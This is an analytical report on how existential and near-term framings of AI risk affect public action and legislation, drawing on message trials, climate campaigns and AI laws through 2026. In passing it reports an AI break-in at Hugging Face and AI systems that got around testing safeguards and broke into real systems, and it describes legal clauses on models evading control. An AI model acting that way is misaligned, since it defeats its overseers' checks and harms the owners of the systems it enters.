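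| Message | Worried | Say they would sign | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 700 | 280 | 42 |
| AI could wipe out humanity | 600 | 120 | 30 |
| A data centre could raise your bills | 400 | 240 | 120 |

The data-centre message ranks last for concern but first, by a wide margin, for action. Many readers who fear extinction don't see how a signature could prevent it, so they never form an intention to sign. Readers who worry about their jobs say they would sign but then decide that it is up to them to find safer work. Fewer people care about the data centre, but those who do know exactly whom to complain to.

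People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, often because they considered retraining their own responsibility. In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now or that threatened others they felt responsible for. It is easier to be angry with a company building a data centre than with a machine that doesn't exist yet. However, on the social network X, posts that express outrage about the subject of a petition spread further, but among posts that spread equally far, the outraged ones are associated with fewer signatures.

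People are also poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a climate trial in which people expected polite messages to motivate them, but urgent ones did better in a field test with more than 350,000 Facebook users. This is a serious problem for any test that relies on stated preferences, including the American one.

Even signing the petition in the British trial required little commitment. People signed online, minutes after reading the message, as part of a study they had already agreed to join. A campaign needs some of them to come to a meeting months later, after its opponents have replied. Hoes and Gilardi's participants likewise read five headlines once and answered immediately. Experiments this short can't show whether an effect fades, or whether years of repeated warnings build concern or wear people out.

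### Making catastrophe believable

The American and British rankings also date from before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The research company Engagious had begun testing messages on AI risk that month and was able to change its script as details came out. It used dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

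In the July round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the later risks as scaremongering. For conservative voters, at least, describing something an AI system has done may work better than naming eminent people who are worried.

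Engagious recommends a message that combines the near-term and existential framings. It starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describes the Hugging Face attack, and only then raises the risk that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or that AI could threaten humans by itself. It ends with specific rules, including government testing and a "kill switch".

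The evidence for that order is suggestive at best. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores in its summary, and it did not compare the recommended order with the reverse. It also made other changes between the rounds, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and any of these could have helped. Participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates of testing or incident reports may not need to mention catastrophe. Conservatives also preferred specific rules to "more regulation."

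An imagined incident can make a danger vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports another test, in which the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was set in the future, while the others came from news reports. People tend to respond more to one person in need than to statistics about many. A warning that everyone will die leaves out the individual, but a speaker using the existential framing can still include one.

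A longer explanation can also change minds, as a public event at Harvard in March 2026 showed. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment if companies developed AI largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares.

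That increase looks larger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the two figures are the midpoints of those ranges. A few people moving up one range can shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

The audience was self-selected, and no comparison group attended a different talk. Some people may have given higher figures because they felt they were expected to, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. The differences within the audience are more informative. Among the 15 people who had previously heard little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. Newcomers appear to be the easiest to persuade, although some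 of those who already knew the arguments may have had nothing new to learn.

### From voters to researchers and donors

Message tests measure the average response of a large public, which suits a campaign that needs millions of votes better than a research field that needs a few people to make a large commitment. A message that leads one person in a thousand to spend a career on alignment and has no effect on the rest would come last in most public tests, but it could still be the best recruiting message available. Trippenbach and colleagues write that people in the AI safety community, themselves included, were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They consider this response unusual, but the people who have it may be the ones recruiters are looking for.

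Young people are the closest group in these tests to the students whom fellowships try to attract. Participants aged 18 to 24 placed existential risk fourth of the six themes, whereas most other groups placed it last or second-to-last. However, most people in this age group will never do technical research, so the result may not reflect the views of those who might.

Established researchers may respond differently from voters, since the researchers in Vael Gates and Collin Burns's study preferred technical material by people in their own field. A message about children and chatbots might get a signature from a machine-learning researcher who is a parent without changing what that researcher works on.

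The experiments apply least to large donors, whose grantmakers already know the arguments well. Small donors may respond more like voters, but none of these studies measured donations. A campaign could cheaply test how framing affects donations by sending each supporter one of two appeals at random and comparing the amounts raised.

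## What climate campaigning shows about fear and side benefits

Experiments on AI messages have measured responses within minutes, and AI campaigns are too young to show what years of alarm do to public support. Climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe since the 1980s, and psychologists have tested their warnings in dozens of countries. Psychologists have also tested *co-benefit framing*, which means arguing for a policy by citing its side benefits, such as jobs or health, instead of the danger it mainly addresses.

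### The theory that fear backfires

Campaigners turned to fear because they hoped it would make climate change more salient (McQueen, 2018). Some researchers thought this was a mistake. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) found that frightening images of climate change attracted attention but seldom got people personally involved, and that images connected to everyday concerns did better.

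The proposed explanation is that people respond to fear differently depending on whether they see a remedy. People who know how to reduce a danger can act on it, while those who know of no remedy can still reduce their fear by deciding that the warning is exaggerated or by avoiding the subject. According to *Climate change anxiety, fear, and intention to act*, strong fear appeals may change behaviour most when they come with effective advice, and provoke the most defensiveness when they don't.

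Feinberg and Willer (2011) gave a more specific reason for denial in *Apocalypse Soon*. Many people believe the world is just, orderly and stable. A forecast that climate change will ruin the lives of children who did nothing to cause it contradicts that belief, and some people doubt the forecast rather than give up the belief.

Feinberg and Willer ran two small experiments. The first involved 97 students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Among people who believed strongly in a just world, a dire message reduced scepticism about climate change if it offered solutions and increased it if it didn't. Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people unscrambled sentences suggesting either that justice prevails or that it often doesn't. They then watched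 two alarming videos, one showing a train speeding towards a small girl. The people primed to believe in justice were 29% more sceptical than the others afterwards and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

Everyone in the second experiment saw the same videos, so the results suggest who resists a dire warning, but not whether a milder one would have worked better. In 2021 the original researchers and two colleagues accepted that the studies had been too small and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*).

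Research on other subjects also suggests that frightening messages do not generally backfire. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, many of them about health. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do, but they did not backfire without it.

The charity that made the videos gave a different defence. Its spokesman told Kaplan that strong messages help activate people who already agree, and that one of its current advertisements was aimed at Congress, not sceptics.

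### A doom message in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person completed one of 11 exercises that experts had proposed, or read a literary passage as a control. One exercise presented the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style.

Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task, searching up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations. The researchers paid to plant one tree for every page completed.

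A message can spread well and still reduce support for the policy it is meant to promote. The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise, but participants planted fewer trees after seeing it than the control group did. It also reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate, even though it made sceptics more willing to share the information.

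People may have planted fewer trees because a few trees seemed pointless against such a large danger, as the backfire theory predicts, or because they ran out of time. The exercises that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the exercises increased planting, but the doom message was not among them. About half of the control group completed all eight pages, which also limited the room for improvement.

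Appeals to fear worked better in the Facebook trial with Extinction Rebellion, where urgent messages had beaten polite ones. The advertisements invited people to a local talk about climate change. LSE reports that pictures of climate damage, such as flooding, attracted more engagement than pictures of protests or diverse groups, and that pictures of damage with an urgent instruction did best. The advertisements gave people something specific to do, which fits the theory about remedies, but responding to one takes little more effort than sharing a fact.

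### What moved Americans to act

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether messages could prompt more demanding actions. The researchers assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 exercises or to a video about tying knots. Participants could then, among other things, sign a petition, donate money or write a letter that the researchers delivered to their representative. They could also promise to join a march, move their savings or change how they lived.

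The table shows the largest effect on each type of action and the result for side benefits. The last column gives *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If *d* is 0.30, a random person who saw the message will outscore a random person in the control group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

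| Message | Type of action | Effect | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns succeed when people act together, and taking part feels good | Raising public awareness | +10 points | 0.30 |
| The same | Political | +6 points | 0.16 |
| America's natural treasures are sacred and must stay pure | Financial | +6 points | 0.21 |
| Climate change costs households more than they think | Lifestyle promises | +6 points | 0.26 |
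| Climate action also brings jobs, growth and better health | All of these | None detected | – |

A message that combined frightening forecasts, injustice and possible solutions did less well than the hopeful message about acting together. Offering solutions may keep fear from backfiring, but this trial gives no reason to think that combining the two works best.

Hope by itself isn't a reliable alternative. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope*, combined earlier studies and found that attempts to make people hopeful increased their engagement only slightly (*d* = 0.08). People who hoped to be able to do something themselves were more engaged, while people whose hope came from thinking climate change wasn't a problem were less engaged. An AI advocate who reassures listeners that developers will solve everything could likewise give them a reason to do nothing.

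The best message also depended on the action. An appeal to patriotism was not among the most effective messages overall, but it raised the odds of writing to a representative by 27%, equivalent to an increase from the control group's 41% to about 47%. The message about sacred places did best for real donations.

Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again two weeks later and found no difference between any group and the control group. Only about a quarter of them replied, so the follow-up was too small to show whether the effects had faded.

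### Jobs and health as reasons

Side benefits had also failed in two earlier experiments, which Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath ran with 1,675 people in total and published in 2016. They found that justifying climate policy by green jobs and innovation, stronger communities or better health won no more support than the usual argument about climate risk. They recommended keeping climate risk as the main justification.

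Health messages have done better in other studies. Chan, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, reviewed 54 studies of written messages. Health messages won more support for environmental policies than messages about the environment in six studies, and there was no difference between the two in four. Health messages also won more support than messages about the economy in all four studies that compared them.

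But that support rarely led to action. Six studies measured real advocacy, such as signing or donating, and health messages did no better than environmental ones in four of them and worse in the other two. Many of the studies were also poorly reported, and only eight of the 44 randomised trials met at least three of the review's five quality criteria.

Paul Bain and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2016 from a survey of about 6,000 people in 24 countries. People who expected climate action to bring economic development or a more caring society were more motivated to act, whether or not they thought climate change was important. The survey could not show whether the belief or the motivation came first, because people who already want climate action may be quicker to believe that it has other benefits.

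Side benefits and present harms need separate treatment because messages about them had different effects. The message about household costs described damage that climate change was doing to people's budgets, health care and job prospects, and it increased both advocacy and people's promises to change their lifestyles. The co-benefits message described good things that climate policy would bring, and it had no detectable effect.

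Some near-term messages about AI advertise a side benefit, as when the British government promoted alignment research as a way to overcome a barrier to AI adoption. Others warn about a present harm, such as chatbots misleading patients. The climate evidence is discouraging for the first approach but not for the second. In the Social Change Lab trial of AI messages, people were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening.

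### From testimony to emergency declarations

On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was warming for reasons other than natural variation. His testimony, which relied more on measurements than on visions of disaster, made front-page news. Later that year the United Nations helped set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science. By 1992 governments had agreed on a climate treaty, which the United States joined.

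Costly measures took much longer. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. Congress did not pass its largest climate law until 2022, 34 years after Hansen testified. A credible warning had quickly led to research, meetings and a treaty without binding cuts. AI warnings might similarly lead to research funding long before they lead to a halt in AI development.

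Campaigners adopted more alarming language in 2018 and 2019. The IPCC reported in October 2018 that to limit warming to 1.5°C, the world would have to cut net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Many headlines reduced this to "12 years" to prevent catastrophe. School strikes inspired by Greta Thunberg spread around the world, and in April 2019 Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in central London for more than a week.

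On 1 May 2019 the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. In June the UK strengthened its legal target for 2050, from an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions to net zero. The government had asked its advisers for advice on a net-zero target about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch, and it could change the target quickly because Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The protests may still have made the advice easier to accept.

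Other declarations led to less. Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of a major oil pipeline. More than 2,000 national and local governments have now made such declarations, most of which are not binding. Counting declarations would greatly overstate what the emergency language achieved.

### Radical groups and moderate ones

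Extinction Rebellion and similar groups may also have affected how people saw more moderate campaigners. A radical group can increase support for moderates in the same movement by making them look reasonable, or reduce it by association. Either change is called a *radical flank effect*. The sociologist Herbert Haines found evidence that radicals helped moderates in the American civil rights movement, where moderate organisations received more outside money as radical ones became prominent in the 1960s.

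In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the effect in two experiments with 2,772 people, using invented climate and animal rights groups. People supported a moderate group more when another group in its movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. MIRI argues for a drastic policy, but mainly through books and essays, so it is doubtful that it makes other AI safety organisations more popular by comparison.

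A British survey found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after, and support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The survey had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of this small rise the protest caused.

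*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt) reports preliminary results from a randomised trial in Britain. Researchers showed each of 100 news articles about disruptive environmental protests to about 26 people. Readers were more likely than a control group to name the environment as one of the country's top problems (up 13%) and slightly more likely to support environmental policies (up 3%). But they were less likely to call themselves environmentalists (down 5%), and their concern about climate change and their intentions to act did not measurably change.

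The researchers leaned towards calling the protests helpful, because policy support probably matters more than identification with the movement. The balance might be different for a research field. If disruptive AI protests had the same effects, they could help pass a law while making machine-learning researchers less willing to identify with AI safety.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

The largest climate law in American history was called the Inflation Reduction Act, and supporters promoted it as a way to lower bills and create American jobs. It provided roughly $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly through tax credits. In December 2021 Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia whose vote his party needed, had rejected President Biden's larger package of social and climate spending, partly because he was worried about inflation. He agreed to the smaller bill the following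 July.

The bill became law in August 2022 after passing the Senate 51–50 and the House 220–207, without a single Republican vote. At most, the new framing helped win over Senator Manchin, whose vote was decisive. His agreement is weak evidence that it did, because he also obtained a smaller budget and new opportunities for oil and gas companies.

The side benefits did not make the Inflation Reduction Act well known. A year after it passed, 71% of Americans in a *Washington Post*–University of Maryland poll said they had heard little or nothing about it. Biden said he regretted the name, because the law had less to do with reducing inflation than with economic growth.

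Supporters hoped that jobs would protect the law from repeal. Companies planned most of their new clean-energy factories in Republican districts, and in 2024 a group of 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to scrap all the energy credits. But in July 2025 Congress cut many of the credits in a large tax and spending law, and only two House Republicans voted against the final version. Credits for electric cars, rooftop solar panels and home insulation ended within six months, and new wind and solar farms lost theirs unless developers met early deadlines. Congress mostly kept the credits for grid batteries, nuclear power, geothermal energy and carbon capture.

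Co-benefit framing may have made the law easier to attack. Opponents said the credits cost too much, which directly answers an economic argument. A voter who supports wind farms because they lower bills can drop them for anything that seems cheaper, while a voter who wants to limit warming still needs a replacement that cuts emissions. Companies that built factories had their own interests to defend, however supporters had described the law.

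It is unclear whether the Inflation Reduction Act would have lasted longer if it had been openly focused on climate. Britain's Climate Change Act has been in force since 2008, although the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised in 2025 to repeal it. In 2024 voters in Washington State chose by about 62% to 38% to keep their Climate Commitment Act. But that law's defenders campaigned partly on clean air and transport funding, and Britain and Washington State were both more favourable to climate policy than Congress was. An openly climate-focused version of the Inflation Reduction Act might never have passed, since a bill to cap national emissions passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate.

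### Where AI differs

Climate scientists can compare old warnings with decades of measurements. Hansen's main 1988 forecast overestimated warming, largely because he assumed higher levels of greenhouse gases than actually occurred, and his model matches the measurements well once researchers correct for that. Nobody has a similar record for checking Paul Christiano's 15% estimate of the chance of losing control of AI.

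Climate campaigners can also truthfully tell people that scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found that telling people about the consensus that humans are changing the climate substantially corrected their estimates of how many scientists agree (*d* = 0.47) and slightly strengthened their own beliefs. Adding that scientists also consider climate change a crisis brought no further gain. Campaigners on AI risk have no comparable consensus about extinction to cite. They can say that about half of surveyed researchers gave it at least a 10% chance, but a sceptic can reply that the other half gave it less.

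Climate campaigners can point to visible damage from floods, fires and heatwaves, and the warming behind that damage will cause more later. Cutting emissions therefore reduces both present and future harm, whichever of the two persuaded a voter. The break-in at Hugging Face is similarly linked to the larger danger that AI advocates fear, but a chatbot's bad medical advice is linked to it much more weakly.

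## Which framing governments have acted on

Warnings that AI could cause extinction led to statements and institutions within months, and later to modest duties for the largest developers. Climate warnings had results in much the same order. Complaints about present harms have led to narrower laws, some of which ban a product.

| Outcome | Mainly after existential warnings | Mainly after complaints about present harms |
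|---|---|---|
| Statements | Bletchley Declaration (2023); a call by leaders from 20 countries (2026) | A British parliamentary committee's call for a comprehensive AI law (2026) |
| Institutions | British and American AI safety institutes (2023) | New tasks for existing agencies |
| Binding duties | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; EU duties for the most capable models | Chatbot laws; EU ban on nudification apps; local limits on data centres |
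| Money | £100 million for a British taskforce (2023), then the Alignment Project | Little that reaches alignment research |

The columns are approximate, because supporters of both framings backed many of these measures. Legislators also tend to avoid the word "extinction" and prefer "catastrophic" or "systemic" risk, which they can define without deciding whether humanity might die out.

### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

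The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 reached heads of government quickly, but it can't explain the £100 million that the British government had promised in April for a taskforce on advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had also discussed existential threats with the heads of three leading AI companies six days before the statement appeared. Eight days after it appeared, he announced a global summit on AI safety. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament.

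At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Their declaration also covered bias and privacy. Britain turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and the United States announced its own institute. Shortly before the summit, President Biden had ordered developers to report safety tests of very large models to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

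Both countries renamed their institutes that year. Britain's became the AI *Security* Institute in February, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The changes set back work on bias, a near-term concern, more than work on catastrophic risks, although they looked like a retreat from the existential framing. The British government said its institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American centre's priorities were "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Both governments kept studying catastrophic risks, although the American list did not mention loss of control.

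### Two Californian bills

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills about catastrophic AI risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The final text of SB 1047 went further than Nate Soares's description of it as little more than a demand for annual safety reports.

| Clause | SB 1047 (veto, 2024) | SB 53 (law, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
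| Name for the danger | "Critical harm" | "Catastrophic risk" |
| Size | Mass casualties, with no number given, or in some cases $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Weapons | A model causes or enables mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | A model gives expert-level help in making or releasing such a weapon |
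| Cyberattacks | A model attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions for doing so | A model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | With limited oversight, a model does something that would be a serious crime for a person | Without meaningful oversight, a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft for a person |
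| Loss of control | No separate clause | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of similar severity | No such clause |
| Main duties | Be able to shut the model down; don't release it if the risk is unreasonable; pay for yearly outside audits | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
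| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's threshold of about 50 people injured is far below the danger that worries MIRI, yet the bill refers to loss of control more directly than SB 1047 did. Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, which suggests that blunt wording was not the main obstacle. SB 53's much lighter duties probably mattered more.

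The politics of SB 1047 support this explanation. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had released the extinction statement. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The bill then passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9.

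Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Use in a high-risk setting is a near-term criterion because it concerns what a system does in a hospital or a bank rather than how powerful it might become. Newsom also governed the state where the leading AI companies were based, and we can't determine from his veto message how much their lobbying mattered.

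After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. Anthropic endorsed it. No AI disaster had occurred in the meantime. Many leading developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks like those SB 53 required, so the law was much less of a burden to them than SB 1047 would have been.

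New York made a similar change within a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. They dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

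### One law for both framings in Europe

The EU's AI Act combines the two framings. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their use. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, with further duties for those that pose "systemic risk". They defined this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could greatly affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

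The preamble to the EU AI Act lists bias and disinformation as risks, along with problems of control and models that copy themselves. Developers of the most capable models have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties can serve both people who fear an AI takeover and people who fear discrimination.

These duties began to apply in August 2025. Those for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for reliability in ordinary use were therefore delayed, while the rules that also cover catastrophic risk stayed in force. The number of companies affected may explain this better than the framing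 does, because only a few developers make models with systemic risk, while many businesses sell or use software for hiring, lending or education.

### Children, chatbots and fake nudes

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI systems that make images of child sexual abuse. The ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Early that year, people had used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of women and children. The victims and the function used to harm them were easy to identify, so legislators could ban that function without working out how thousands of businesses should test their software.

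California's law on companion chatbots also began with identifiable victims. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In January 2025 the state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, and Garcia campaigned for it. In August the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his death. Legislators passed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it in October.

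SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. Families can sue. But industry won enough changes that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support before the bill passed.

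On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless companies could show that the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared the bill would amount to a complete ban for minors. On both catastrophic risk and child safety, he rejected the bill that could have kept a product off the market and signed a milder one. A near-term framing got SB 243 through the legislature quickly, but it didn't prevent the veto of AB 1064.

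### The data-centre ballots

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

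No campaign about existential risk has won a similar vote. The results fit the British message trial, in which messages about environmental harms made people more willing to act than messages about extinction did. Local voters also faced an unusually simple decision about a building whose downsides they would bear themselves.

Local votes against data centres do little for alignment research. They don't fund it, and the developer can build elsewhere. If enough towns refuse, computing power may become scarcer and AI progress slower, which some people who fear extinction would welcome. But a council that blocked a project over water use would have little reason to object if the company trained the same model in a data centre that used less water and had its own power station.

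### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a group campaigning to prevent the development of superintelligence, has tested the existential framing on politicians. It asked British parliamentarians to sign a statement that repeats the extinction warning and adds that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". Those who sign also praise specialised AI for helping science and medicine, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

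More than 100 UK parliamentarians signed a statement containing the word "extinction", according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The staffers and MPs who first saw the statement had all predicted that nobody would sign anything with that word in it. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

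By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Both assessors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They found that, among politicians who had not already backed the campaign, about 48.5% of those who took a meeting signed afterwards. This rate covers only politicians who agreed to meet, so it doesn't show that half of Parliament would sign.

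The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The closest is Zero Hour, which has gained about 45 parliamentary supporters a year for a climate and nature bill. ControlAI gained about 94 a year if it began in December 2024, as the assessment assumes. García Martínez dates the first requests for support to September, which would lower the rate to about 75. Even the lower rate is fast for a group with about three people briefing British politicians and no contacts in Parliament when it started.

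Signing did not commit anyone to a particular bill or to any spending. The Labour government had promised binding regulation before it took office, so Labour MPs who signed were asking it to keep that promise. Friends of the Earth persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion in the 2000s, and its campaign ended with the Climate Change Act, but ControlAI's campaign has not yet led to a law.

The existential framing has produced proposals in the UK Parliament. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors put forward an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’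 AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills of this type very rarely become law.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban and seek an international agreement. The government refused (*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan, 2026). By October, ministers still could not agree which risks to regulate, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Meanwhile, Parliament's human rights committee was asking for a comprehensive law because existing laws were not equipped for AI's risks (*UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, The News International, 2026).

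García Martínez thinks deepfakes, especially sexualised ones, helped alongside the extinction message, because they led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was good enough. ControlAI may therefore have got some of its meetings about extinction because of present harms. After one politician interrupted her to say that they could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do, she began to mention practical steps earlier.

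### What changed the prime minister's position

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. He set out four principles: control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

Burnham said he had been persuaded by a letter from the AI Security Institute the day before, which warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also cited AI-assisted cyberattacks, which organisations had reported more of in November than in the previous six months combined. He had spoken to other leaders and to AI companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to intervene. He did not mention ControlAI, although it says it has briefed the prime minister's office.

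Burnham credited Sunak with setting up the institute. The existential concern of 2023 thus influenced policy three years later through an official body that could examine the evidence and had ministers' trust. Advocates who want lasting influence might therefore value an institution more than a summit declaration. But Burnham has only stated principles, which he called the start of a conversation, and has not promised a law.

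### World leaders, Washington and Beijing

In September, other leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, had signed a similar statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories cite AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. They call for mandatory testing before release, shared incident reports and work towards an international institution. The statement does not mention extinction. The United States, China and Britain were not among the original signatories.

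Two days later, the heads of major AI companies used blunter terms when they asked the United Nations for regulation. Dario Amodei told delegates that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and create a federal AI agency (The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026)). The bill had not become law by early December.

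The US government had already acted on advanced models without waiting for Congress. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for officials to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. So officials who rejected the language of AI safety have interfered with companies more directly than SB 53 allows California to.

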